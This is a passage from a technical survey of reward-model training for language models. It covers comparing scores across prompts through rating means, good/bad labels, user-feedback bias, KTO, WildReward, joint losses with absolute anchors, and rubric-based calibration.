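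The permuted-mean model is trained on shuffled targets that are unrelated to the prompts, so unless it memorises them, the best it can do is give every prompt the same average score. This removes differences between prompts that a model without any level target would keep. Even so, permuting the means worked about as well as omitting them at the larger size and only slightly worse at the smaller one, so the levels that the omitted-mean model learned without a target carried little more useful information than constant ones.

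The gain of 0.118 is equivalent to raising 12 of every 100 kept responses by one grade. Selecting by the ratings themselves beats random selection by 0.96 points. The omitted-mean model achieves 39 percent of that improvement and the correct-mean model 52 percent. No model could reach 100 percent, because each response has only one rater and part of each rating is unpredictable error. A developer filtering a large dataset gets a worthwhile improvement from labels they already have, but much of the possible gain remains unrealised.

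The result doesn't show that the levels are right, because the test ratings come from the same source as the training ratings. If lenient raters tended to get certain topics, the correct-mean model would learn to score those topics higher, and this would look like an improvement on the test. All the responses also come from one 43-billion-parameter model, so the levels partly reflect which prompts were hard for that model.

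### The same test with HelpSteer2 pairs

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski repeated the experiment with a different training set, which answers part of this objection. They trained on 6,667 pairs of responses from HelpSteer2 and tested on 378 validation prompts from HelpSteer. The two datasets have different prompts, raters and response sources, so learning the habits of HelpSteer2's raters would help only to the extent that HelpSteer's raters shared them. They also trained Bradley–Terry models on the same pairs.

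| Training on HelpSteer2 pairs, 1.7B | Average rating of kept responses | Within-prompt accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct means | 3.222 | 0.681 |
| Permuted means | 3.144 | 0.664 |
| Omitted means | 3.162 | 0.650 |
| Bradley–Terry | 3.042 | 0.668 |
| Bradley–Terry with the rating gap as a margin | 3.072 | 0.668 |
| Regression on 1 for the preferred response, 0 for the other | 3.054 | 0.629 |

The correct-mean model again selected the best responses, by 0.078 over permuted means, 0.060 over omitted means and 0.180 over Bradley–Terry, with all three intervals above zero. This time it also had the highest within-prompt accuracy, so some of its advantage could come from better ordering. To check, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had each model pick the best of the four responses to each prompt, which doesn't depend on levels. The correct-mean model's picks were rated only 0.016 higher than the Bradley–Terry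 model's, with an interval that includes zero, so ordering explains little of the 0.180 gain. It explains more of the 0.060 gain over omitted means, where the best-of-four difference was 0.043.

Levels helped even though the between-prompt share of HelpSteer2's ratings is close to zero. A low share means only that the rating of one response doesn't help predict the rating of the other. The average of the two ratings still measures how good that pair is. Two excellent responses rated 4 each and two poor ones rated 1 each both have a gap of zero, so a loss without the level part treats them alike. With the level part, the model learns from these pairs what excellent and poor responses look like.

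With k responses per prompt and a between-prompt share of s, the level part (the prompt averages) contains a fraction (1 + (k − 1)s)/k of all the variation in ratings. This is 51 percent for HelpSteer2's pairs, where s = 0.02, and 43 percent for HelpSteer's groups of four, where s = 0.24. A model trained only on gaps therefore ignores roughly half of the variation in ratings, even when the ratings hold no information about which prompts are harder.

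Regression on 1s and 0s shows that the squared-error loss doesn't help by itself. Every pair then has an average target of 0.5, so the level part teaches the model that all pairs are equally good. Only 0.13 of the resulting model's score variation was between prompts, the lowest share among the 1.7B models. The model was slightly more accurate on held-out preference pairs than ordinary regression and Bradley–Terry (0.753 against 0.745 and 0.748), but it selected responses rated 0.17 points lower than ordinary regression did. Giving the Bradley–Terry loss the size of the rating gap helped only a little, which fits with a gap containing no information about level.

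Some features of the set-up favour the correct-mean model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tuned the training settings for ordinary regression and reused them for the permuted and omitted versions, though the Bradley–Terry models had their own search. The size of the gain is also uncertain. They lost the weights of the 1.7B permuted and omitted models after scoring, and the retrained models put the correct-mean model ahead by 0.103 and 0.042, compared with 0.078 and 0.060 originally. The ordering held, but differences of two hundredths of a point are too small to rely on.

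Higher-rated training data should make a better language model, but Modrzejewski and Radzikowski didn't test this by training one on the responses that their matched models selected. A preliminary test compared language models trained on data from two other filters, only one of which removed each prompt's average score. It found no difference, but it wasn't sensitive enough to show that the language models were equally good.

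The advantage may also shrink with size, since larger models may infer levels that their training doesn't specify. On the same 378 prompts, the three released 7-to-8-billion-parameter reward models trained on comparisons chose responses rated 3.20 to 3.27, and the three trained on ratings chose responses rated 3.28 to 3.33. The average difference, 0.07, is less than half the 0.180 difference between the small models. But these six models differ in their training data as well as their losses, and two of the three trained on ratings had HelpSteer's own ratings in their training data.

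## Training on good/bad labels and user satisfaction

A good/bad label records only whether a response meets a standard. Developers can get these labels from test programs, raters or users' reactions, often more cheaply than careful grades. A reward model trained on them gives an acceptability score, which estimates the probability that a judge would label the response good.

### The logistic loss on one response

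Let z be 1 if a response has a good label and 0 if it has a bad one. The model gives the response a score r, and σ(r) is its predicted probability of a good label. Training minimises

$$L = -z\log\sigma(r) - (1-z)\log\big(1-\sigma(r)\big).$$

A response with a score of 2 has a loss of 0.13 if its label is good and 2.13 if its label is bad. This loss applies the logistic function to one score, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss applies it to the difference between two, so only this loss changes when the same number is added to every score for a prompt. For example, if a prompt has a good response scoring 1 and a bad one scoring −1, adding 3 to both leaves the Bradley–Terry loss at 0.13. With good/bad labels, the loss on the good response falls from 0.31 to 0.02, but the loss on the bad one rises from 0.31 to 2.13.

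A yes-or-no label fixes the level of the reward when it describes a single response, but not when it compares two. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats comparison training as binary classification, with a pair of responses as the input and the better one as the label. The logistic loss then recovers the true reward only up to a constant.

If the model gives the same score to a group of responses, and a fraction p of them have good labels, the loss is smallest when that score is log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of a good label. A score of 0 therefore means a 50% chance of a good label, 1.39 means 80%, and −1.39 means 20%.

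The advantage of good/bad labels is that a probability means the same thing on every prompt, as long as the label does. A score threshold of 1.39 would then accept any poem or proof with at least an 80 percent chance of being labeled good. Uncertainty also has a clear effect on the score. The legal answer from the previous section, which looked right to the model and had a 75 percent chance of being correct, scores 1.10 here. A developer who wants to avoid failures should rank it below an answer that is certain to be correct.

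A good/bad label doesn't record differences between responses that pass. If every judge would pass both an adequate answer and an excellent one, any gap between their scores reflects only the predicted probability that each passes. Better responses often have a higher chance of passing, so a yes-or-no classifier of user satisfaction can capture some rankings, though it separates excellent answers poorly. Peng and colleagues go too far in arguing that such a classifier can't serve as a reward model because it doesn't capture rankings.

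Early results for good/bad labels were also discouraging. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) compared models trained to tell better text from worse with models trained only to imitate good text. Learning the distinction helped a lot on three tasks with graded quality, such as judging summaries, but made little difference on six tasks with only two possible labels, such as whether Python code passes its tests. The paper measured accuracy on each task, so these results don't show whether scores are comparable between tasks.

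### When the share of good examples changes

Developers often change the mix of labels before training. Suppose a developer's logs hold 80 good responses for every 20 bad ones, and the developer discards three-quarters of the good ones at random to balance the data. In a group of similar responses that had the same mix as the logs, good and bad labels are now equally common, so the model gives the group a score of 0, although 80 percent of such responses are good. The score is too low by log 4, about 1.39.

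The discarding divides the odds of a good label by four for every kind of response, so adding 1.39 to every score restores the right probabilities. In general, if the share of good labels is s in the training data and t in the data the developer sampled from, the corrected score is

$$r + \log\frac{t}{1-t} - \log\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

Raising the share of positive examples in the training data can shift predicted probabilities a lot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether users of Meta's chatbot would react to a message with a heart. About 0.1 percent of messages get one, but the researchers raised the share to 10 percent of their million training examples. This multiplies the odds of a heart by 111, so a predicted probability of 50 percent corresponds to a real probability of about 0.9 percent.

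The correction is valid only if the sampling depended on the label alone. It would be wrong if the share of good responses rose because a stronger language model wrote the responses. Any given response would be as likely to be labeled good as before, and the better responses would already get higher scores, so adding a constant would count the improvement twice. The correction also doesn't help if raters become more lenient, because they may relax their standards more on some topics than on others.

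The share of good responses usually differs by type of prompt. Suppose two-thirds of the logged prompts are arithmetic questions, with 95 percent good responses, and one-third are legal questions, with 50 percent good responses. The overall share is again 80 percent. The table shows the score of a typical response to each type of prompt.

| | Arithmetic | Legal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct score | 2.94 | 0 |
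| After discarding three-quarters of all good examples | 1.56 | −1.39 |
| After balancing each type separately | 0 | 0 |

Adding 1.39 to both scores corrects the second row. In the third row, the same constant would make both types look 80 percent reliable, which is too high for the legal answers and too low for the arithmetic. Balancing each type separately has created a prompt offset. Removing it takes a different constant for each type, which the developer can calculate only from that type's share.

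Balancing the good and bad labels within each prompt removes all information about levels. The previous section's regression on 1s and 0s did this by labeling one response in each pair good and the other bad.

### How steady the bar is

Even with the right mix, scores are comparable only if "good" means the same on every prompt. A program that checks responses applies the most consistent standard. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski use one such source, IFEval, in their tests of selection across prompts. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can verify, and it comes with a strict checker and a looser one. Each checker applies the same rule to every prompt, though someone had to choose how strict that rule is. A pass can still be stronger evidence of quality on some prompts than on others. If one programming problem has thorough tests and another has only a few, wrong code will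 pass more often on the second.

The standard for rater approval is less consistent. Like grades, it depends on how lenient each topic's raters are and whether they judge responses relative to the prompt. Using only unanimous labels reduces noise but changes what the probability means. In one baseline of *RLBFF* (2025), a response gets a "yes" for helpfulness if all three raters called it perfectly or mostly helpful, and a "no" if all three called it slightly helpful or not helpful. Other responses get no label.

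Suppose 60 percent of raters would approve a response, 30 percent would reject it and the rest would place it in the middle. Of the raters who take a side, two-thirds approve. Three independent raters all approve it 21.6 percent of the time and all reject it 2.7 percent of the time, so if only unanimous labels are kept, eight in nine are approvals and the model learns a probability of 0.89 instead of 0.67. Requiring unanimity triples the log-odds, though a score of zero still means that approval and rejection are equally likely. Scores will therefore be more spread out on prompts where raters judge independently than on prompts where they tend to make the same mistakes.

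User reactions have the least consistent threshold, since nobody tells users when to react. Han and colleagues found that heart reactions cluster in conversations about emotional connection with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing, and that people often use them to end a conversation warmly. A correct answer to a tax question may please its reader just as much and get no heart. A model could therefore predict hearts perfectly, with probabilities comparable across prompts, and still be a poor guide to which response is better.

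Han and colleagues chose hearts because they were associated with continued use. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8 percent higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5 percent for a thumbs-up. In a live test, the language model trained with the largest weight on hearts received 28 percent more of them than the baseline, and its tone became more positive and bubbly. Too much weight led to repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" They warn that the heart model, used alone, would mainly reward positive tone.

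Their model predicted live behaviour well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts. But they computed every average on the same 10,000 prompts, so differences between topics in how often people leave hearts mostly cancel. The result supports using the scores to compare language models on fixed prompts, but it is little evidence that they can compare responses to different prompts.

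### Who leaves feedback

Most users say nothing about a response, and those who do are not a random sample. If a developer drops the silent users and trains on the rest, the model learns the odds of a good label among people who reacted. Let q be the share of users who are satisfied with a response. Let a₊ be the share of satisfied users who show it and a₋ the share of dissatisfied users who show it. The model's ideal score is then

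$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} + \log\frac{a_+}{a_-}.$$

The last term is a base-rate shift like the one above, but here users decided which responses got labeled. If the ratio a₊/a₋ is the same on every prompt, the shift is constant and doesn't affect selection. But the ratio probably varies. Someone whose code doesn't run will probably report the error, because the chatbot might then fix it, while someone who dislikes a poem may just leave. The figures below are invented.

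| | Code | Poems |
|---|---|---|
| Users who are satisfied | 80% | 80% |
| Satisfied users who show it | 2% | 5% |
| Dissatisfied users who show it | 60% | 10% |
| Good labels, as a share of all labels | 12% | 67% |

Users are equally satisfied with both, but the poems' scores end up 2.7 points higher. More feedback of the same kind would make the scores more precise without removing this error. To correct it, the developer would have to estimate the reaction rates separately for each topic, for instance by asking a random sample of users whether they were satisfied.

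Han and colleagues count silence as a bad label, which keeps silent users in the data. But the score then depends on q times a₊, the share of users who are satisfied times the share of satisfied users who react. A topic where few satisfied users react can therefore score as low as one where few users are satisfied.

### KTO and its implicit reward

Good/bad labels became a common way to train language models after *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) showed that they could replace comparisons. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), then the standard method for training without a separate reward model, uses pairs of responses, whereas Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only single responses with labels. The name refers to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point.

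KTO's implicit reward is how much more likely the language model in training, π_θ, is to write a response than a fixed reference model, π_ref, on a log scale:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

The loss is λ_D[1 − σ(β(r_θ − z₀))] for a good example and λ_U[1 − σ(β(z₀ − r_θ))] for a bad one. Here z₀ is the reference point, β sets how steeply the loss changes around it, and the two λs weight good and bad examples. Training therefore pushes r_θ above z₀ for good responses and below it for bad ones.

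In theory, z₀ is the average implicit reward of the language model's own responses to the prompt. Sampling those responses is slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate one z₀ for each small batch of training examples. They pair each prompt with another prompt's response, average the implicit rewards of these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero.

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on the same preference data with KTO and with DPO. The KTO model solved 53.5 percent of the grade-school math problems in the GSM8K test, compared with 40.0 percent for the DPO model. KTO scored 50.0 percent when trained on only one response per prompt, and 49.5 percent without the reference point. In another experiment, KTO still outperformed DPO after the researchers discarded 90 percent of the good examples and raised the weight of the rest to 13.33.

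These results measure the trained language model's answers and don't test whether the implicit reward is comparable across prompts. The shared z₀ looks like an anchor, and good/bad labels can in principle carry information that comparisons lack. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that adding a prompt offset to a reward function while holding z₀ fixed doesn't change the Bradley–Terry preferences or the optimal language model, but does change the distribution of values (the sizes of the gains and losses that people perceive).

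But the implicit reward can hardly represent a prompt's level, because the probabilities of all responses to a prompt must add up to one. Suppose the reference model gives a good answer 95 percent of the time on an easy prompt and 5 percent of the time on a hard one. After training, the language model always answers well on both, and the good answers keep their relative frequencies. All of these answers deserve the same good label, but their implicit rewards differ. Each good answer to the easy prompt has become 1/0.95 times as likely, an implicit reward of 0.05, while each good answer to the hard prompt has become 20 times as likely, an implicit reward of 3.0.

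The implicit reward therefore measures improvement over the reference model. Ethayarajh and colleagues derive the general form from the ideal solution of KL-regularised reinforcement learning. When the log ratio is multiplied by β, the strength of the KL penalty, the implicit reward equals the true reward minus β log Z(x), and Z(x) is large on prompts where the reference model already does well. Selecting data across prompts by implicit reward would favour good answers to hard prompts over equally good answers to easy ones. That may suit a developer looking for useful training examples, but the implicit reward does not measure whether an answer is acceptable.

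Most of the KTO experiments used labels made from comparisons, so the labels held no information about levels. The researchers labeled the preferred response good and the other bad, which they call a naive assumption. KTO also accepts naturally unpaired labels, but the limit on the implicit reward would remain.

Later work extends the method to new models and tasks. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies it to diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it word by word. *MR-Align* (2025) uses it to make reasoning models more factual. Both keep the log ratio as the reward, so good answers to easy prompts still get rewards close to zero.

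### WildReward: satisfaction labels from real conversations

Peng and colleagues went back to training a separate reward model, with labels from WildChat, a large public collection of conversations with chatbots. Users there rarely rate responses, so the researchers looked for evidence of satisfaction in the users' next messages. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, classify 10,000 of these follow-up messages. About 82 percent were neutral, 17 percent negative and 1 percent positive. In a sample the researchers read, most of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous response.

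gpt-oss-120b sorted follow-ups into five classes: rejection, correction of an error, neutral, positive engagement, and clear satisfaction. The researchers dropped the neutral class and numbered the others 1 to 4, leaving about 186,000 labelled responses. They used these responses to train models with 4 and 8 billion parameters with the ordinal loss, so the scores separate more than two levels of satisfaction.

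Some of the labels are inferences about what users thought. If a user's message was neutral but resembled a positive message within two turns, the researchers relabelled the response as positive. This added 12,310 examples and enlarged the positive group by 29 percent. They checked 20 of these and found that 90 percent supported the relabelling. When the user's message was unclear, the instructions also let gpt-oss-120b label the response by its own judgment of quality, as positive if the response was excellent or as a rejection if it was poor.

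The added positive examples imply that roughly three in ten of the final labels are positive, compared with about one in eighteen of the non-neutral messages in the first survey. No constant can correct for this difference, because the researchers also changed the definition of a positive label.

The corrections for justified refusals, described in the first section, show how easily the level of one kind of response can move. They changed 572 labels, about 0.3 percent of the data. The researchers tested the 4-billion-parameter model on pairs of a refusal and an answer, with and without them:

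| Training labels | Prefers the refusal when the request is sensitive | Prefers the answer when the request is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| With the refusal corrections | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without them | 28.5% | 97.0% |

Peng and colleagues present the gain on sensitive requests as proof that the corrections work. But the loss on harmless requests suggests that the corrections raised the scores of refusals in general, as well as teaching the model which refusals are justified. A developer using a single threshold would have to check the results on both kinds of request.

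The number of users also matters. Peng and colleagues trained models on datasets of equal size, one with ten times as many users as the other. The models trained on more users were consistently more accurate on comparisons. With fewer users, each person's habits of praise and complaint make up more of the data.

To test WildReward across prompts, Peng and colleagues took 5,000 held-out WildChat examples, labelled them by the same procedure and reduced the labels to positive or negative. They discarded some negative examples to balance the classes. Two researchers then read the rest and removed any negative example whose label at least one of them thought reflected personal taste rather than a poor response, which left 948 examples. The measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive response scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, whatever their prompts. Peng and colleagues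 report that WildReward did significantly better than the reward models trained on comparisons, and they credit its training on a single global scale.

That conclusion is weakened because the test labels come from the same kind of source as the training labels. Both depend on which WildChat users give feedback and how gpt-oss-120b interprets it. In the invented example of code and poems, users were equally satisfied with both, but a model that ignored the response and scored every poem above every piece of code would have an AUC of 0.79 if each topic supplied half the labels. WildReward, unlike the pairwise models, could learn such a pattern from its training data. Reading the negative examples doesn't remove the pattern, because the complaints about code are genuine. The competing models were also trained on different data, so the test can't separate the effect of the ordinal loss from the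 effect of training on WildChat.

Peng and colleagues' other tests of WildReward don't depend on the absolute level of its scores. On RewardBench, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 86.0, below most of the models they compared it with. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether length and style distort a model's scores, it scored 69.7, higher than all the models in the comparison. They also used it to train a language model, with good results, but it only picked the best and worst of eight responses to each prompt.

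Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran the previous section's selection test on HelpSteer's validation responses with the 8-billion-parameter WildReward. The responses it selected had an average rating of 3.24, compared with 2.83 for random selection, so its scores were still useful on data from a different source. But the pairwise models' selections averaged 3.20 to 3.27, so WildReward's advantage on WildChat did not carry over to HelpSteer. HelpSteer's raters judged helpfulness under written guidelines, and a model of user satisfaction might reasonably rank some responses differently.

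## Adding an absolute anchor to comparison data

Comparisons order the responses to one prompt finely but don't determine the prompt's offset, the constant added to all its scores. Ratings and good/bad labels constrain the offset, though they order responses less finely, so a developer can train on both, using comparisons to set the order and a smaller number of absolute judgments to set the offset.

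### One loss with two terms

The joint loss adds an absolute term to the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$L = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big) + \lambda \sum_{\text{labels}} \ell\big(r(x,y),z\big).$$

Here ℓ is the previous section's logistic loss on a good/bad label z, and λ is the weight on the absolute judgments. Squared error on a rating would also work. The absolute judgments don't have to cover every response in the comparisons.

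The two scores for a prompt are m + g/2 and m − g/2, where m is their midpoint and g is the gap between them. The Bradley–Terry term depends only on g, so the absolute term alone determines m, however small its weight λ is. The weight matters for the gap because both terms affect it. In the first section's poetry example, comparisons alone give a gap of 1.0 and ratings alone give a gap of 2, so minimizing the joint loss gives a gap between those values. A developer who wants comparisons alone to set the gap can apply the squared error only to the prompt's average score, but the gaps will then be in log-odds while the levels are in grades.

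Suppose the comparisons have fixed the gap between two scores at 2, so the scores are m + 1 and m − 1, where m is their midpoint. The table shows the absolute loss for different values of m, first when the better response is labeled good and the other bad, and then when both are labeled good.

| Midpoint m | Scores | Loss with one good and one bad label | Loss with two good labels |
|---|---|---|---|
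| −3 | −2, −4 | 2.15 | 6.15 |
| 0 | 1, −1 | 0.63 | 1.63 |
| 1 | 2, 0 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 4, 2 | 2.15 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 11, 9 | 9.00 | 0.0001 |

With one good and one bad label, the loss is smallest when the midpoint m is 0, which puts the boundary between good and bad halfway between the two responses. With two good labels, the loss keeps falling as m rises and never reaches a minimum. With two bad labels, the same happens as m falls. The labels show which side of the boundary the responses are on, but not how far from it.

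The usual remedy is a prior that penalises extreme offsets. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 2 adds m²/8 to the loss, which puts the midpoint for two good labels at 1.64. With a standard deviation of 1, the midpoint is 0.72. The developer's choice of prior therefore largely determines how good these responses appear. More labels reduce the prior's influence only slowly. If ten judges all pass both responses, the midpoint under the wider prior rises only to about 3.5.

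Graded criteria give better information. Suppose judges also ask whether each response is close to the best possible. This stricter test has a difficulty of 3, meaning that a response scoring 3 passes it half the time, while the ordinary test has a difficulty of −1. If both responses pass the ordinary test and fail the strict one, the loss is smallest when the midpoint of their scores is 1, halfway between the two difficulties, and no prior is needed.

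Labels on similar prompts also constrain a prompt's scores, because all prompts share the model's weights. Scores therefore run away only on kinds of prompt where every label is the same. The labels must be real absolute judgments, since labels derived from the comparisons contain no information about the absolute level of the scores.

### How an anchor drifts

A reward model trained on ratings first and then on comparisons can lose the score levels it learned from the ratings. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, training in this order produced a model whose scores were far outside the rating scale.

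For one pair, the Bradley–Terry loss pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down by the same amount, 1 − σ(g), where g is the chosen score minus the rejected score. The loss therefore has no gradient along the offset, which shifts both scores together. If each score were a separate parameter, training on the pair would leave its average score unchanged.

But a network computes all its scores from shared weights. Write ∇r for the list of numbers that shows how much a score changes when each weight changes. A plain gradient step of size η changes the weights by η(1 − σ(g))(∇r_c − ∇r_r), and for a small step the midpoint then moves by

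$$\Delta m = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta\,\big(1-\sigma(g)\big)\big(\lVert\nabla r_c\rVert^2-\lVert\nabla r_r\rVert^2\big).$$

A training step raises the midpoint of the two scores if the chosen response's score is more sensitive to the weights than the rejected one's, and lowers it if the chosen score is less sensitive. This difference in sensitivity need not be related to how good the responses are. Each step also moves the scores on other prompts. The comparison loss doesn't depend on the midpoints, so it never corrects their drift. Because the drift can differ from prompt to prompt, subtracting one constant from all scores at the end won't undo it.

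*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025), a paper on choosing which pairs to send to annotators, analyses a simpler case in which the score is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response. The Bradley–Terry model then becomes a logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. The paper leaves out the constant term because comparisons can't determine it.

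The same reasoning applies to any feature that both responses share. Suppose one feature is 1 for legal questions and 0 for all others. Two answers to the same question always have the same value for this feature, so comparing them gives no information about its weight. If the regression stage learned that legal answers tend to be a grade worse, later comparisons can't confirm or correct this.

The direct way to prevent drift is to keep the absolute term in the loss during the comparison stage. A safeguard that takes less compute is to regularly rescore a fixed set of rated responses to many kinds of prompt during training, and to stop if their average scores move. This check only detects drift on the kinds of prompt in the set.

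### Rubric-Calibrated Preferences

In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) fit an offset and a spread for every prompt. They use comparisons to set the order and a checklist to set the scale. They work at Cohere, which sells search models, and their method scores documents a search engine has found for a query. Each query has a pool of about 150 documents, and a language model makes all the judgments.

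The first stage is a tournament within each query. The judge reads ten documents at a time and gives each a score from −5 to 5. Schmidt and colleagues keep only the differences between those scores, so it doesn't matter if the judge is more generous with one group than with another. On their main datasets they collect 216 groups per query. They choose the groups at random at first, then focus on documents whose order is still uncertain. They then fit a Bradley–Terry model to give each document a score relative to the others in its pool.

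In the second stage, the judge answers five yes/no questions about each document. It again reads ten documents at a time, but is told to judge each one on its own. Each document appears six or seven times across 100 groups.

The third stage uses item response theory, the branch of test statistics that includes the Rasch model. Documents take the place of test-takers and the five criteria take the place of test questions. The version here, the two-parameter model, gives each criterion c a difficulty β_c and a discrimination γ_c, which sets how sharply the chance of passing rises with quality. The probability that document i passes criterion c on query j is

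$$P(\text{pass}) = \sigma\big(\gamma_c(\tau_j\,\theta_i + \alpha_j - \beta_c)\big),$$

where θ_i is the document's tournament score, α_j is the query's offset and τ_j is its spread. The calibrated score is τ_jθ_i + α_j. Since τ_j is positive, calibration never changes the order of documents within a query. The criteria have the same β and γ on every query, and this links the queries.

The fitted values below are for NanoBEIR, a collection of 649 queries from 13 search datasets.

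| Criterion | Question about the document | Difficulty | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topical relevance | Is it clearly on the subject? | −2.57 | 1.17 |
| Information utility | Does it have specific information that helps? | −2.00 | 1.05 |
| Entity or detail match | Does it discuss the particular thing the query names? | −0.25 | 0.94 |
| Direct answer | Does it answer the main question outright? | 0.71 | 1.16 |
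| Thorough treatment | Does it cover the subject in depth? | 4.12 | 0.69 |

A document with a calibrated score of 0.71 has a 50% chance of passing the direct-answer criterion, whatever the query, which makes scores comparable across queries.

The fitted spread varies about threefold across queries, from 0.86 at the 5th percentile to 2.72 at the 95th. Suppose that, of two documents for the same query, the weaker has an even chance of passing the direct-answer criterion and the stronger is one tournament point ahead. The stronger document passes 73 percent of the time if the spread is 0.86 and 96 percent if it is 2.72. The same tournament gap can therefore represent quite different gaps in quality, though Schmidt and colleagues note that part of the variation in spread is estimation error.

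Queries on which every document passes every criterion, or none does, pose the same problem as two good labels. Schmidt and colleagues handle them with bell-shaped priors, centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 2 for the offset, and on 1 with a standard deviation of 1 for the spread.

### How well the calibration works

To check the scores against human judgment, Schmidt and colleagues hired 46 contractors, who gave 7,080 grades to 2,268 documents without seeing any scores. For each query, the researchers compared the average score of the graded documents with the average human grade. The rank correlation between the two averages, which is 1 if they put the queries in the same order, was 0.538 for raw tournament scores and 0.795 after calibration.

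They also correlated scores with grades for individual documents, pooled over all queries. The table includes a version with tournament scores standardised within each query. BRIGHT contains queries that take reasoning to answer, and ViDoRe v3 contains pages from business, government and educational documents.

| Score | NanoBEIR | BRIGHT | ViDoRe v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw tournament score | 0.641 | 0.681 | 0.693 |
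| Standardised within each query | 0.515 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| Calibrated with the five criteria | 0.830 | 0.753 | 0.760 |

Standardising made the scores worse on all three datasets. It removes real differences, as centring each rater's grades does. The criteria add information that rescaling the tournament scores cannot.

The gain from calibration is much larger on NanoBEIR than on the other two, but some of it may come from the test itself. The contractors answered four questions worded like four of the five criteria, which Schmidt and colleagues say was deliberate. A fairer test uses passages that assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had graded years earlier under their own guidelines. On those passages, calibration raised the pooled correlation by 0.054 for the 2020 queries and by 0.031 for the 2019 queries, though the interval for 2019 included zero. Calibration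 still seems to help, but less than when it is measured against the contractors' grades.

The checklist supplies the scale, and the tournament breaks ties within a query. To test what each contributes, Schmidt and colleagues also scored documents by the share of criteria they passed, with no tournament. These scores separated about as many pairs of search models as the full method did, but left many documents tied. Three other language models, judging blind, preferred the full method's top ten documents in 81 to 99 percent of the queries where they had a preference.

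Calibration also rarely changed which of two search models won on a given query, reversing the winner in 7 of 289 contests. Like within-prompt accuracy, such contests are a poor test of whether scores are comparable across queries.

### Applying it to chat responses

All this evidence comes from document ranking. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that a shared rubric could calibrate chatbot comparisons in the same way, and that the calibrated score could serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, but they tested neither idea.

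Chat data would be harder in at least two ways, because preference data usually has only two responses per prompt and both are serious attempts. A query's pool, by contrast, holds 150 documents, most of them irrelevant. Raw tournament scores are centred on the pool's average, so a document's distance from the irrelevant ones already partly reflects its absolute quality, which may be why the raw correlation was as high as 0.538. With two chat responses, the midpoint of the raw scores carries no information about quality.

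Two responses also give far fewer answers for fitting a prompt's offset and spread. With the NanoBEIR parameters, suppose two responses have calibrated scores of 1 and −1, and the judge answers the five criteria once for each. Even if the spread were known, the offset estimated from these ten answers would have a standard error of about 0.9, roughly half the distance between the difficulties of "has specific information" and "discusses the particular thing". The fit would also have to estimate the spread from the same ten answers. Cutting the offset's standard error to 0.2 would take about 19 times as many independent answers, and repeated answers from the same judge aren't fully independent. A developer would do better to predict the offset and spread from the text of the prompt, so that similar prompts share information, or to fit one offset and spread for each type of prompt.

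The criteria must also mean the same thing across prompts. "Answers the main question outright" is clear for a factual query but not for a poem. Difficulty varies even among search datasets. The criterion for matching the particular detail has a difficulty of −0.25 on NanoBEIR and 0.70 on BRIGHT. On the government assessors' queries, it was easier to pass than the criterion for having useful information, the reverse of the intended order. Schmidt and colleagues warn that scores are comparable only within one calibration fit. Because the judge reads ten documents together, it may still grade each one relative to the other nine, even with a checklist, as human raters may when they rate responses side by side.

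### Quality regions on a nine-point scale

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) builds the anchor into the reward model's scale. Its Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model is a language model prompted to score a response from 1 to 9. The probabilities it assigns to the nine digits are rescaled to sum to one, which gives each response a distribution over grades, p(s). The reward is the mean of this distribution.

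They train it on comparisons, by maximising the probability that a grade drawn for the chosen response is higher than one drawn for the rejected response:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p_c(s)\sum_{t=1}^{s-1} p_r(t).$$

The scale has fixed ends, but this loss doesn't determine where between them a pair of scores should fall. If the model is certain that one response is a 9 and the other an 8, the preference probability is 1, and it is also 1 for a 2 and a 1. The level has to come from what the language model already associates with the numbers. The prompt helps by describing 1 to 3 as bad, 4 to 6 as normal and 7 to 9 as good.

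Region flooding tuning adds the anchor by giving each response an absolute label of good, normal or bad. The sum above now counts only grades in the regions that match the labels. For a good response preferred to a normal one, the probability becomes the chosen response's chance of a 7, 8 or 9 times the rejected response's chance of a 4, 5 or 6, so scoring the pair 2 and 1 gives a probability of zero.

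This rule, taken literally, gives a 7 the same credit as a 9, so training would stop spreading responses apart once they were in the right regions. To avoid this, the researchers widen the target, a step they call flooding. On a grid with the chosen response's grade on one axis and the rejected response's on the other, they expand the square of allowed grades into a triangle. Training then has a reason to keep raising the chosen response's grade and lowering the rejected one's. This loosens the anchor a little, because some grades outside the labelled regions also earn credit.

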